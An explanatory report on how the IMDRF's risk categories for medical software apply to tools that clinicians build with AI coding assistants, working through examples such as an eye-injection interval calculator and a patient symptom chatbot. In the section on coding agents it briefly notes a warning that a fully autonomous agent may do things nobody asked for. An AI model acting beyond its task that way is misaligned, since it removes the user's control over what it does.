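# Intended-use risk tiers for medical software and the AI tools that clinicians build themselves

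## What is software as a medical device, and how do clinicians build AI tools without programming?

Software as a medical device (SaMD) is software that does a medical job, such as estimating a patient's risk of stroke, without being part of a machine like a scanner or a pump. Regulators classify it by its maker's stated use and by how serious the patient's situation is, and they expect more of the maker in higher categories. This arrangement suits companies, but since 2025 clinicians who cannot program have been building working tools by describing them to an AI model, often only for their own use.

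### What makes a product a medical device

*Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2013), a paper of definitions from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), defines a medical device as any instrument, machine, implant, software or similar article that its manufacturer intends for use on human beings for a medical purpose. These purposes include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring and treating disease, similar purposes for injuries, supporting life, controlling conception, and getting information from specimens such as blood. The definition excludes medicines because a device cannot achieve its main effect by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means. It applies regardless of how complicated the product is or what it costs.

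SaMD is software that meets this test "without being part of a hardware medical device". Software counts as part of the hardware if the hardware needs it to achieve its medical purpose, so the program that drives an infusion pump is not SaMD, but a phone app that helps diagnose a rash is. Software that only provides information can also qualify, since the IMDRF's notes mention aids to diagnosis, screening, prognosis and prediction. Billing and other administrative software has no medical purpose, so it is not a medical device. Software for making or maintaining devices also has no medical purpose, so an AI coding product does not become a medical device when somebody uses it to build one.

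The IMDRF is a voluntary group of medical device regulators from around the world. It has no power over device makers, and its documents are not binding until a country adopts them. It supplies a common vocabulary, and in 2014 it added a framework that sorts SaMD into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest). The two most important terms in the vocabulary are intended use and manufacturer. Intended use is the purpose the manufacturer intends for the product, as shown by its specifications, instructions and other information. A manufacturer is the person or organisation responsible for designing or making a device and making it available for use under their own name.

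### Three ways to build without programming

"Vibe coding" is the popular name for making software by describing it to an AI model in ordinary language. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025. *The VIBE-HI framework* (Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, 2026) uses it strictly, for cases where the builder never reviews the code. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026), a guide from a group based largely at Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London, uses it more loosely, for anything from leaving all the work to the model to working carefully alongside it. The looser sense is more practical, because nobody can tell from the finished tool how much checking went into it.

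The distinction may not matter much for people without training. *From Prompting to Verification*, a 2026 survey of 162 vibe coders, included 54 people who were not software developers, 46.3% of whom said they never code without AI. Someone who always relies on AI to code can test what a program does but will struggle to judge its code.

Ong and colleagues describe three ways for clinicians to build AI tools without programming. The simplest is to ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to write a program. The chatbot returns blocks of code, and the user copies them into a text editor or programming environment, runs them, and pastes any error messages back into the chat. This process is fragmented, and the user has to connect the steps and check the code for mistakes and security holes.

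Integrated platforms eliminate the copying. Lovable and Replit run in a web browser and combine the chat, the code editor and the running program, so the user can type a request and try the changed app at once. They build the screens as well as the server and database, which a beginner might not think of, and they can host the app. Ong and colleagues rate these platforms the best suited to beginners. The drawback is that users depend on the vendor, because the whole code base sits on its platform.

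Coding agents such as Claude Code, Devin and OpenClaw work towards a goal under the user's direction. They plan the job in steps, write the code, run it and revise it. Users don't strictly need to know how to program, but Ong and colleagues think experienced developers get the most out of agents. They also warn that a fully autonomous agent may do things nobody asked for, so it needs to run in an isolated environment.

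Building with any of these products is iterative. The clinician decides on the smallest useful version, describes it with as much context as possible, runs the result, tries some awkward inputs, and pastes any errors into the chat until they stop, then repeats the process for the next feature. Ong and colleagues advise saving the prompts and a copy of each working version, because models readily produce tangled code that the clinician cannot later change.

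Ong and colleagues' list of tools dates from April 2026 and is already out of date. It places Cursor among the integrated platforms, but Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported at the end of November that Cursor is now Grok Build, and Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes a product rebuilt around agents. The list also gives Claude 3 as Anthropic's model, whereas Lovable announced in September that its platform was offering Claude Opus 5.5. It omits Bolt.new, a platform mentioned by Aidan Barreirinha and Colin Whaley in Healthy Debate's *The software we deserve*. It also omits GitHub Copilot, which Ong and colleagues treat as a forerunner that only completed code. However, *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, found that Copilot was among the tools that writers on vibe coding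 name most often, behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The distinction between platforms and agents has also become less clear. Replit and Lovable now both have agents, so a clinician who picks a platform as the beginner's option may be using an agent without having chosen to.

### Tools that AI wrote and tools that run on AI

A tool written by AI does not have to use AI when a clinician runs it. *I'm a GP who's built 10 apps* (Blashki, 2025) describes how an Australian GP with no coding background made ten apps with Replit's agent, most of them in two or three days. One checks whether a GP's management plan fits the guidelines. A builder could make an app like that in two ways. An AI-written tool would contain a set of rules that the model wrote once (if the patient has this condition and takes that drug, show this warning) and then run them like any other program. An AI-running tool would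 send the plan to a language model each time the doctor pressed the button and show the model's answer.

A tool that follows fixed rules and one that runs a language model might look identical on the screen. Fixed rules give the same output for the same input, so a careful builder can test them on cases with known answers and expect the results to hold. A wrong threshold, however, will be wrong for every patient who meets it. A language model produces text by probability, so its comments on the same plan may differ from one day to the next. Unless the model runs locally, the plan also goes to the servers of another company, which may replace the model. When Lovable brought in Opus 5.5, the change affected the code the platform would write next, but not the code of existing calculators. By contrast, replacing the model that a tool runs on could change the tool's advice overnight without the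 clinician doing anything, unless the clinician had tied the tool to one version of the model.

The IMDRF's definition applies regardless of the software technology, so none of this affects whether a tool is SaMD. Both versions of the guideline checker have the same purpose, so if one is SaMD, the other is too.

Clinicians are making both kinds. Barreirinha and Whaley list calculators for tapering the steroid prednisone and decision-support checklists that export into medical records, and say a prototype costs less than 30 US dollars. AuntMinnie's *Imaging fellow tries vibe coding to solve radiology challenges* covers five local radiology tools that a group published in a specialist journal in April 2026. Ophthalmologists have reported a nomogram, a chart for planning laser eye surgery. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi say its makers derived it from 1,268 eyes and built it entirely by prompting.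 Chatbots are generally the kind that runs AI, and a tutorial by Singh and colleagues (2026), *Clinician-Led Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, shows clinicians how to build them.

### Two tools from eye clinics

Ong and colleagues describe two tools closely enough to follow in detail. By their account both run on fixed code.

The smaller one is a calculator for the interval between eye injections. Many patients with retinal disease have regular drug injections into the eye. The doctor lengthens or shortens the interval by two to four weeks at a time, within a range of four to sixteen weeks, depending on how the eye is doing. To set the next interval, the doctor needs to know the last one, which often differs from the plan because appointments slip. Few electronic record systems calculate it, so doctors end up counting weeks on a calendar during a busy clinic.

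The calculator has two date fields, with the second defaulting to today, and shows the time between them in weeks and days. Its developer built a working version in under fifteen minutes by giving a browser-based platform a series of plain-language prompts. Ong and colleagues estimate that it saves about 30 seconds per patient. They describe no measurement to support this estimate, but if it is roughly right, the tool saved as much time as it took to build within a single clinic of thirty patients. The developer is the only user, and checked both the code and the results by hand before relying on them.

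The Cataract Calendar is a bigger project that schedules eyedrops after cataract surgery. Patients go home with one to three kinds of drops, each on its own timetable, and some doses taper over weeks. Many patients lose track. Ong and colleagues cite electronic monitoring studies in which the average eye surgery patient took about half the doses. In 2024 the innovation forum at Moorfields made this problem a theme of its hackathon, and the Cataract Calendar won. The user enters which eye the surgeon operated on, the date of surgery and whether the patient has diabetes. The tool then produces a month-by-month schedule showing the type, number and timing of drops for each day, which the patient can take home as a black-and-white printout.

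The team built the prototype in Lovable and is moving it to a subscription platform. It has gathered comments from patients but had not yet run a pilot in surgical care when Ong and colleagues wrote, so there is no evidence so far that the calendar helps patients miss fewer eye drops. The two tools also differ in who has to deal with a mistake. A doctor who sees an odd interval can count the weeks again, but a patient given a wrong schedule will probably follow it. Ong and colleagues account for this difference in their own three-tier scheme, which sorts tools by audience and use.

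### How common is it?

Nobody knows how many clinicians have built an AI tool. There is plenty of evidence that clinicians use AI, which is easy to mistake for evidence that they build tools.

Pungitore and Mosier (2026), in *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians*, surveyed staff and medical students at one academic centre in Tucson, Arizona, in May and June 2026. Of the 44 people who answered, 43 had used "non-institutional" AI, meaning tools that the institution neither provides nor manages, for work in the previous six months. Twenty-eight had used chatbots, 28 had used decision-support or diagnostic AI, and at most three had used autonomous agents. The 97.7% figure for overall use is nearly worthless as an estimate, because only 2.2% of the roughly 2,000 people who were sent the survey replied, and they were quite possibly the keenest. The survey also measured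 whether clinicians use AI tools, not whether they build them. None of its ten categories covers app-building platforms like Lovable, and it doesn't distinguish a respondent who asked ChatGPT to tidy an email from one who asked it for a dosing calculator.

Surveys with better samples support the general picture. The American Medical Association's 2026 survey found that 81% of physicians use AI professionally, more than double the share in 2023 (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* surveyed 70 clinicians at one large academic centre in late 2025. Of the 54 who replied, two thirds used AI in clinical practice. Unauthorised use seems less common. In a poll of 518 healthcare professionals by Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells AI tools, 17% admitted to having used an unauthorised one (Fierce Healthcare, *57%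 of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*).

*The 2026 benchmark for building with AI in healthcare* (Paubox, 2026) comes closest to a survey of who builds these tools. Paubox, which sells email security to healthcare organisations, surveyed 151 healthcare leaders in July 2026. Clinical staff were building software with AI coding assistants at 38% of their organisations, IT staff at 84% and developers at 58%. Four in five organisations had put patient-facing tools into use, and 53% had built chatbots or virtual assistants, so tools that run AI are evidently not rare.

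The 38% is a share of organisations that already use coding assistants, not of clinicians, and a single nurse is enough for a hospital of 5,000 people to count as a "yes". Paubox's survey also misses some use, because leaders can report only the tools they know about and would probably miss a calculator that one doctor keeps in a browser tab. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi call adoption "largely invisible", which seems fair, but it also means that nobody can say whether adoption is widespread.

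### Where the definitions meet the tools

Under the IMDRF's definitions, a medical device is something that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, and the evidence of that intention is what the manufacturer has written about the product. The interval calculator's developer is its only user and had no obvious reason to write instructions for it. If the calculator has no manufacturer, regulators have no stated intention to classify it by, and nobody has the duties that come with a risk category.

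A doctor who designs a tool and shares it with their department may well count as a manufacturer, because the IMDRF's definition covers individual people as well as companies. Can risk tiers based on intended use govern the software that clinicians build themselves, and who would do the work expected of a manufacturer under those tiers?

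## How does the IMDRF framework assign a risk category?

The four categories come from IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), written by the forum's SaMD working group. Regulators call it N12, its reference number, because a 2013 paper of definitions has the same main title. The maker states what the software's output is for and how serious the patient's situation is, picks one of three levels for each, and looks up the category in a nine-cell table. Picking the levels takes judgment, and some of the working group's own examples don't fit its definitions.

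### What the output is for

When the group wrote N12, most rules for device software dealt with software inside machines. Regulators judged it largely by the physical harm a device could do, based on whether it passed energy or substances into the body, how invasive it was, how close it came to sensitive organs and how long people used it. An app that estimates stroke risk instead harms a patient when somebody acts on a wrong answer or the right answer comes too late. The group therefore made the use of the information its first factor, called "significance of the information provided by the SaMD to the healthcare decision". This factor has three levels.

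The framework classes software's purpose as **to treat or diagnose** if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. Treating includes preventing or mitigating a disease through another device or a drug. Diagnosing includes screening for and detecting a disease.

Software **drives clinical management** if its output guides the next test or treatment. It might help a doctor use a drug safely, predict a patient's risk of disease, contribute to a diagnosis, sort patients by urgency or pick up early signs of illness.

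Software **informs clinical management** if its output will not trigger any action soon. It might list treatment options, or gather information about a patient, a drug or a disease in one place.

Two of the group's examples, both about skin lesions, show the difference between the top two levels. The first program analyses a lesion's growth pattern and identifies it as malignant or benign, so it diagnoses. The second takes pictures and tracks growth to supplement the other information a healthcare provider uses, so it drives clinical management. Both programs concern the same possible disease, which may be fatal, but the first is in category IV and the second in category III.

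The line between driving and informing is harder to draw. Suppose a program lists the three recommended drugs for a condition. It tells the doctor the options, which is informing, but the doctor will probably choose the next treatment from that list, which sounds like driving. The group itself mixes the two in an example of a program that guides the next diagnostic step for astigmatism. It cites the rule for software that drives clinical management, but its explanation uses the definition of informing, that the output will not trigger any action soon. Astigmatism is not serious, so the program is in category I either way, but in a critical situation it would be in category II if it informs and III if it drives. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, find the boundary just as vague in draft EU rules that reuse it, and expect inconsistent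 decisions.

### How serious the situation is

The second factor is the "state of the healthcare situation or condition", which also has three levels. The group describes each level by the disease, treatment, patients and users.

| | Critical | Serious | Non-serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Death, lasting disability or another grave decline in health | Unnecessary procedures such as a biopsy, or long-term harm that timely treatment could limit | Accuracy matters, but irreversible harm does not hang on it |
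| Disease | Life-threatening, including incurable states | Moderate in progression, often curable | Slow and predictable, manageable even if incurable |
| Treatment | Major | Not major | Minor and usually non-invasive |
| Chance to notice an error | Sometimes too little time to reflect on the output | Usually enough time to spot a wrong recommendation | Users can spot a wrong recommendation |
| Patients | Fragile with respect to the disease, such as children | Not fragile | People who may not be patients at all |
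| Users | Trained specialists | Trained specialists or lay people | Trained specialists or lay people |

The group does not state how many of these features a case needs, or which takes priority if they conflict. If a program estimates someone's risk of bowel cancer years ahead, the situation could count as critical because the disease is life-threatening and may need major surgery, or as serious because there is plenty of time to question the estimate.

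One note overrides the table when lay people use the software in a serious situation without support from specialised professionals. The maker should then treat the situation as critical, which raises the category by one level whatever the output is for. The group gives no reason, but the definitions suggest it is that users in a serious situation are expected to spot a wrong recommendation, and people without medical training often can't. The note doesn't affect software for non-serious conditions.

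### The nine cells

Once the maker has picked a level for each factor, the table gives the category.

| Role of the output | Non-serious situation | Serious situation | Critical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informs clinical management** | I | I | II |
| **Drives clinical management** | I | II | III |
| **Treats or diagnoses** | II | III | IV |

The group calls the impact of category IV very high, III high, II medium and I low. The two factors carry equal weight. If we score each from 1 to 3, the category is the sum minus two, with a minimum of I. Software that diagnoses a trivial condition therefore shares category II with software that informs doctors about a deadly one. The categories are only relative to one another. The group attaches no probability or number of injuries to any of them, and the software's error rate does not affect its category.

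### The definition statement

The maker records its choices in a definition statement with three parts. Part A gives the software's medical purpose and identifies whether its output is used to treat or diagnose, to drive clinical management, or to inform clinical management. Part B identifies the healthcare situation as critical, serious or non-serious. Parts A and B determine the category. Part C describes the core functionality, meaning only the features essential to the role described in A and B, and helps the maker manage later changes.

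The group's first principle is that categorisation "relies on an accurate and complete SaMD definition statement". It does not require anyone to run the software or watch a doctor use it. *Implementing the human right to science in the regulatory governance*, a legal analysis of AI in healthcare, stresses that risk is characterised mainly by what the manufacturer reports about intended use. A manufacturer that described a diagnostic program as a source of background information would get a lower category for it, at least until someone compared the description with the product.

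Three further rules govern how the statement works in practice.

If the statement covers several conditions, the product is assigned the highest category that applies to any of them. The group's example is software that combines laboratory tests to recommend diagnoses for kidney function, cardiac risk, iron and anaemia. Some of these conditions may be non-serious, and software for those alone would be in category I. The others are serious, so the whole product is in category II. To get the lower category, the maker would have to remove the serious conditions from the statement.

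Software keeps its own category when it is connected to other products or works as a module in a larger system. A risk calculator inside a hospital's record system is categorized according to its own statement, whatever else the system does.

The category needs reassessing if a change to the software alters the definition statement. The group expects manufacturers to assess how each change affects the category and the core functionality. Its examples include a modified algorithm, a new feature, a different way of displaying data and a new operating system. Adding a diagnostic feature to a program that only stored readings would raise the category. Rewriting the algorithm behind an existing diagnosis, or replacing the language model that a clinician's tool runs on, might not raise it, because the purpose and the patients stay the same.

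### Three examples, worked through

The group illustrates the scheme with 23 examples. Three of them cover most of its range.

**Acute stroke imaging (category IV).** The software analyses brain images of patients who are having a stroke and distinguishes a blocked vessel from a bleed. Doctors treat a blocked vessel with a clot-dissolving drug, which could kill a patient with a bleed. Part A of the statement is "diagnose", because doctors act on the answer within minutes. Part B is "critical", because the patient is fragile, the condition is life-threatening and time is short. The framework assigns category IV to software that diagnoses in a critical situation.

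**Heart disease or stroke risk score (category II).** The software uses a person's data to predict their risk of a future stroke or heart disease, so that someone can plan prevention. Predicting risk counts as driving clinical management. The group reasons that treatment is not normally time critical here, which makes the situation serious, and driving in a serious situation is category II. However, the group mistakenly cites the rule for software that informs in a critical situation. That rule also gives category II, but a reader who combined "drive" from the explanation with "critical" from the cited rule would arrive at category III.

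**Stored blood pressure readings (category I).** The software stores past readings for a healthcare provider to review later. It doesn't trigger any near-term action, so its role is to inform clinical management. The IMDRF treats the healthcare situation as serious, which puts the software in category I. A non-serious situation would also give category I, while a critical one would give category II.

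Three risk scores that the group categorises also show the effect of the second factor. The group puts a score for bowel cancer in a high-risk population in category III, the score for heart disease or stroke in II, and a score for migraine in healthy people in I. All three predict a disease that the person may never get. The category falls as the condition becomes less serious and the people less fragile, even if the software stays the same. The gap between the first two is debatable, since heart disease and stroke also kill people and a prediction of bowel cancer is rarely more urgent.

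### Where the examples strain the rules

The insulin calculator is the worst-fitting example. Patients with diabetes enter the carbohydrate in a meal, their blood glucose and the exercise they expect to do, and the software calculates an insulin dose. The group puts it in category II, reasoning that it aids the treatment of a condition that is not normally time critical.

But the users are patients. If they have no specialist support, the note about lay users makes the situation critical, and the category becomes III. The category therefore depends on what counts as support, which the group does not define. Most people who inject insulin have a clinic that helped to set their doses, and the group may have meant this to count. Category III still seems the better reading, because nobody from the clinic checks the dose before a meal, and too much insulin can cause a dangerous drop in blood sugar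 within hours. There is even a case for IV, because the patient acts on the dose at once, and immediate action distinguishes software that treats.

At least four other examples are in a different category from the one that a strict reading of the definitions suggests.

| Example | Group's category | Strict reading | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin dose calculator for patients | II | III | Lay users in a serious situation |
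| Phone app that detects interrupted breathing and wakes the sleeper | III | IV | Lay users in a serious situation |
| Sound therapy for tinnitus | III | II | Minor treatment is a feature of non-serious situations |
| Software that sends carbon dioxide levels from a ventilator to a database | I | II | Patients on ventilators are often critically ill |
| Wearable sensors that alert carers of elderly patients to signs of infection | I | II or III | Finding early signs is driving, and the patients may be fragile |

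The group offered these cases as illustrations, and added details could justify most of the categories it assigned. The tinnitus might be severe, or the ventilator patient might be stable at home. Still, a maker with a new product will probably look for the nearest example before working through the definitions, and four of the five examples that fit the definitions poorly would lead that maker to too low a category. Two careful people can apply N12 to the same product and disagree by a whole level, which matters for tools whose makers have no regulatory department to ask.

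### What has no effect on the category

Before settling on two factors, the group listed 16 aspects of software and its setting that can affect patient safety. They include how usable the software is, how much users rely on it, whether users can see its inputs and methods, how good the clinical evidence is, how complex the underlying model is, what platform it runs on and how the maker distributes it.

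Some of these affect the category indirectly, because the definitions of the three situations include the type and stage of the disease, the fragility of the patient and the user's chance of noticing an error. Most of the others do not affect it. The group names transparency and technological characteristics as examples of aspects that are important but "do not influence the determination of the category". By the same logic, the strength of the clinical evidence does not change the category.

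The category also doesn't depend on the maker's competence. The group notes that the considerations a product raises "can also vary by the capabilities of the manufacturer" and by the rigour of the process behind it, but it uses neither to set the category. A company with a testing department and a doctor who prompted an AI model for fifteen minutes would get the same category for their products if they wrote the same definition statement.

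The group says it kept the scheme to two factors because intended use reveals only some of the 16 aspects, and those are generally of two kinds. It wanted the category to follow from a description of the product. This lets a maker work out the category before writing any code, which is the best time to decide how carefully to build. The category also stays the same when a phone app moves to a server, and two products with the same purpose start with the same expectations, whoever made them and however they work.

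The seriousness of a wrong answer is also easier to judge than its likelihood. To include technology or competence in the risk category, a regulator would have to estimate how likely a given program is to fail, and the IMDRF acknowledged in 2025 that experts have no broadly accepted method for quantifying this.

The later part of N12 advises makers on other aspects, such as development standards, monitoring after release, information security and the danger that users come to rely on the software too much. It warns that testing alone cannot establish that software is safe, so makers also have to build confidence in its safety through the way they work. The category indicates how much care a product deserves, and the maker has to provide that care. This division of labour is sensible if there is a competent maker to follow the advice.

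### Not a legal classification

A category in N12 has no legal force. The group states that its framework "is not a regulatory classification" and does not replace any country's own classes. It compares the categories to the grades of protection against lasers, which sort products by level but do not determine what a regulator should require of each. It also thought regulators would need to do more work before using the scheme for regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps some of this caution on its web page *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, which reproduces the nine cells as a "possible" framework.

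*Impact of the Regulatory Framework on Medical Device Software Manufacturers* reports that EU and US legislation have both drawn on the IMDRF framework, but that each jurisdiction has aligned its rules with it differently. A product in IMDRF category II is therefore not automatically a class II device.

### What the 2025 document adds

By 2024 the working group thought its older documents needed refinement. That March, MiRa Jacobs of the FDA, one of the group's chairs, said in a presentation that the pace of technological change had "tested these documents" (Jacobs (2024), in *SaMD Working Group Update*). The group had drafted a new document, N81, but the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), a trade body, reported that people were already misreading it as a replacement for N12. EFPIA's *IMDRF SaMD WG Comment Form* (2024) proposed a paragraph to rule this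 out, and the final text of N81 contains it almost word for word.

IMDRF published that final text, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, in January 2025. It supplements N12 and also covers software that is part of a hardware device. It has no risk categories of its own and no table for assigning them. It is meant to help makers describe their software fully enough for other people to understand the risks.

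N81 starts with the statement of intended use. N12 calls for a purpose, a situation and the core functionality, while N81 suggests naming the disease, the patients, the users, the setting, any circumstances in which the software should not be used, its inputs and outputs, and how the output fits into clinical work. An appendix provides a fill-in-the-blank model paragraph. The document then lists fifteen features for a fuller description, in four groups: the medical problem, the context of use, the function of the software and how it changes.

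N12 does not use several of these features to assign a category. N81 describes autonomy on a scale. At one end, a clinician considers the output before deciding anything, and at the other, the output affects care with no human involved. Software in between filters out normal results by itself and refers abnormal ones to a clinician. Explainability ranges from a decision tree that a user can follow to a black box. The features for change include whether the software updates itself or the maker or user controls the updates. A guideline checker with fixed rules and one that runs on a language model would have quite different N81 descriptions, even though N12 gives them the same category.

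N81 also covers likelihood, which N12 does not. Risk managers usually combine the severity of a harm with its probability. Because there is no agreed way to estimate the probability that software will fail, the IMDRF suggests setting it to 1. The maker assumes that the software will give a wrong answer, asks how bad the consequences would be, and then estimates, where possible, how likely other factors are to turn the error into harm. For the insulin calculator, the maker would assume a wrong dose and ask whether the patient would notice before injecting it. The IMDRF wants makers to do this early in the design, before they add any safeguards.

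N81 does not provide a way to turn the fifteen features into a category. The IMDRF doubts that rigid categories are always possible or useful, and says it aims to give insight into how people reach a category "without prescribing a single 'correct' and universal category". This approach acknowledges the disagreements that N12's examples can cause, but does not settle them. EFPIA had asked the group to explain how a program's ability to learn relates to the nine cells, but the final document does not connect the two.

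Freyer and colleagues think regulators should move beyond N12's two factors, which they call a "comparatively narrow and now dated conception of software risk". They object that the European Commission kept both in its proposed reform of December 2025, when N81 was already available. IMDRF's page *Software as a Medical Device* lists one of them, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, as a participant in the working group, so the criticism does not come only from outsiders. But N81 offers regulators a vocabulary, and legislators still need a rule for assigning classes.

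The IMDRF may eventually write a new risk framework. Jacobs listed one, building on N81, among the group's future opportunities. The group has since turned to predetermined change control plans, which let a maker get advance approval for changes it can foresee. It consulted on these plans in late 2025, according to IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device Working Group Update* (2026). The group still lists N12 among its published documents.

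### Which regulators have adopted them

The IMDRF asks its members and official observers each year how far they follow its documents. A regulator has "implemented" a document if it follows all the relevant elements, concepts and principles, and "partly implemented" it if it leaves some out or applies the document to fewer products. The answers below are for September 2025 and come from the implementation report by IMDRF (2025).

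| Reported level | N12 (2014) | N81 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | Australia, Brazil, China, EU, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, US | Canada, EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, US |
| Partly implemented | Argentina, Canada, Japan, South Korea, UK | Australia, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, UK |
| Not implemented | None | Argentina, Russia |

Every regulator on the list reported using N12 at least in part. Only about seven months after N81's publication, eleven reported using it at least in part. China had no entry for N81.

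These figures show that the vocabulary has spread, but they are weak evidence that regulators apply the same rules. Regulators assess themselves, and a country can report that it has implemented N12 without using the four categories in its law. The EU reports that it has implemented N12, although its legal classes are I, IIa, IIb and III. Answers also change between editions. The US reported partial implementation of N12 in IMDRF (2024), full implementation in 2025, and partial implementation again in the September 2026 edition (IMDRF (2026)), which gives no reason for the change. That edition also adds China to the regulators that have partly implemented N81.

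## Which categories would clinician-built tools receive?

This section applies the IMDRF framework to six tools: a department rota, the injection-interval calculator, the Cataract Calendar, a surgical risk calculator, an AI summary of a patient's record and a symptom chatbot for patients. If each builder has one clear use in mind and has written it down as a definition statement, the framework gives most of these tools a sensible category. Even then, for five of the six, one judgement about how people will use the tool can move the category by a level or more.

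### A department rota

*Assigns a department's doctors to shifts, taking account of their leave, contracted hours and skills.*

The rota has no medical purpose, so it isn't SaMD and has no category. IMDRF lists patient registration and visit scheduling among the functions that do not make software a device, and a staff rota is less directly involved with patients than either. A bad rota can still hurt people, for instance by leaving a stroke unit without a stroke doctor, but device categories don't cover that kind of harm.

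A new feature could change the tool's category. If the builder made the tool rank patients on the waiting list by urgency, it would be doing triage, which counts as driving clinical management. The category would then be I, II or III, depending on the conditions on the list, and one critical condition would be enough for III.

### The injection-interval calculator

*Shows an ophthalmologist how long ago a patient had their last eye injection, to help set the interval before the next one.*

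The tool would be a date calculator without the second half of that sentence, which makes it SaMD by giving it a medical purpose, the treatment of retinal disease.

The calculator reports a past interval between treatments, and the doctor chooses the next one after examining the eye, so the calculator's role is to inform. Patients can lose their sight if treatment is late, but the doctor has time to recount the weeks, so the situation is serious rather than critical. Software that informs in a serious situation is in category I.

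The calculator's role is the weak step in this argument. Driving clinical management includes guiding the next treatment, and the doctor lengthens or shortens the interval that the calculator shows. On that reading, the calculator is in category II. Someone who considers blindness a long-term disability could also call the situation critical, which would raise either category by one level. The calculator could therefore be outside the framework or in any category from I to III. Category I fits best, because the doctor bases the decision on the state of the eye and can check the subtraction of one date from another in a minute.

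### The Cataract Calendar

*Turns a prescription for eyedrops into a daily timetable for a patient to follow at home after cataract surgery.*

This calendar is SaMD that drives clinical management, though a sceptic could say it only reprints a prescription. Its makers want patients to miss fewer doses, and the IMDRF's definition of driving clinical management includes support for the safe and effective use of a medicine. The calendar also resembles the IMDRF's insulin calculator, which aids treatment by giving patients a dose.

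The category then depends on how serious the situation is. The weeks after cataract surgery are more convincingly classed as serious, which gives category II, because missed drops could let inflammation do lasting damage, and preventing that damage is the reason for prescribing them. Someone who sees those weeks as a routine recovery with minor treatment would call the situation non-serious, which gives category I. If patients use the calendar without specialist support, a serious situation counts as critical under the note about lay users, and the category becomes III.

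For software that patients use alone, that note removes the middle column of the table, so software that drives clinical management falls in category I or III, never II. Two people who disagreed about whether missed drops do lasting harm would place an unsupported patient's calendar two categories apart.

The category depends just as much on who fills in the form. If a nurse enters the details, checks the printout and hands it over, the patient has support, so the calendar is in category II. If the patient types the date of surgery into a web page at home, the same code is in category III.

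### A surgical risk calculator

*Estimates the risk of serious complications for an adult considering a knee replacement, to help the surgeon and patient decide whether to operate.*

Software that predicts a patient's risk to guide the next treatment is SaMD that drives clinical management. The healthcare situation is harder to classify because the features in the IMDRF's definitions conflict. For example, a worn knee gets worse slowly and people can manage it for years, which suggests a non-serious situation, but a knee replacement is major treatment, which suggests a critical one.

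A wrong answer from the calculator could lead to an unnecessary operation. Avoiding unnecessary interventions is part of the IMDRF's definition of a serious situation, so the calculator falls in category II.

If the surgeon showed the estimate only after the decision to operate, as part of the consent discussion, the calculator would inform clinical management rather than drive it, and would be in category I. The same formula for frail patients facing emergency bowel surgery would be in category III. The IMDRF's own risk scores, for migraine, heart disease and bowel cancer, cover the same range. The matrix seems to handle risk scores well as long as the statement names the patients and the decision.

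### An AI summary of a patient's record

*Uses a language model to summarise a patient's record for a doctor to read before a clinic appointment.*

The IMDRF's definition of informing includes gathering clinical information in one place, so the summary is in category I for most outpatients and category II for patients in intensive care. Excluding it would be strange, since the IMDRF puts even software that only stores blood pressure readings in category I.

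The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) would probably not class a record summariser as a medical device. Its guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) covers software that turns clinical conversations into notes, but the reasoning applies to record summaries too. One of its examples is a product that drafts a discharge summary or letter using the patient's electronic record. The MHRA does not regard this product as a device because it presents existing information for a clinician to review and edit, and recommends nothing new. Adding suggested diagnoses would make it a device. Advertising a plain summariser as guiding diagnosis and treatment planning would also make it a device, even if the software stayed the same.

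The Royal College of Physicians raised concerns about this position and pointed out that it departs from earlier NHS guidance. Suppliers previously had to register their products with the MHRA as class I devices to join the NHS supplier list. The regulatory treatment of summarising software therefore changed even though the software stayed the same. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, asks hospitals to have a process for reviewing new functions that could change a product's status.

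The MHRA's examples mostly record an encounter, while a doctor reads this summary before one. A doctor can check a letter about a conversation they have just had against their memory, but may never notice that a summary of 400 pages they haven't read left out an allergy. For this sort of reason, *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) puts discharge summaries in the lowest of three tiers and case summaries for ward rounds in the middle one. The IMDRF framework doesn't make this distinction, unless someone argues that a summary read before the encounter drives clinical management.

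### A symptom chatbot for patients

*Asks adults about their symptoms and advises them to call an ambulance, see a doctor or wait.*

The chatbot sorts people by urgency, so it is SaMD that drives clinical management. Its users could have anything from a cold to a heart attack. When a statement covers several conditions, the highest category applies, so the situation is critical and the chatbot is in category III. If it also told users which disease they probably had, and they acted on that at once, it would be diagnosing and would be in category IV.

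The builder could get a much lower category by restricting the chatbot to hay fever. Advice about a non-serious condition is in category I, and a diagnosis of one is in category II. However, someone with chest pain can still describe it to the chatbot, and the language model may well answer. Under the MHRA guidance, an unintended output does not by itself create a new intended purpose, but the agency expects makers to design products that behave consistently with the stated purpose.

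### Three tiers for clinician-built tools

Ong and colleagues designed their scheme specifically for tools that clinicians make by vibe coding, and they attach expectations to each tier.

| | Tier 1: personal tool | Tier 2: team workflow tool | Tier 3: patient-facing or decision-support tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on clinical decisions | None | Indirect | Direct |
| Testing | By the developer | By the developer, possibly with a professional developer | Institutional review, with a professional developer |
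| Governance | None | A named person maintains the tool; IT or information governance staff may need to be involved | Information governance review |
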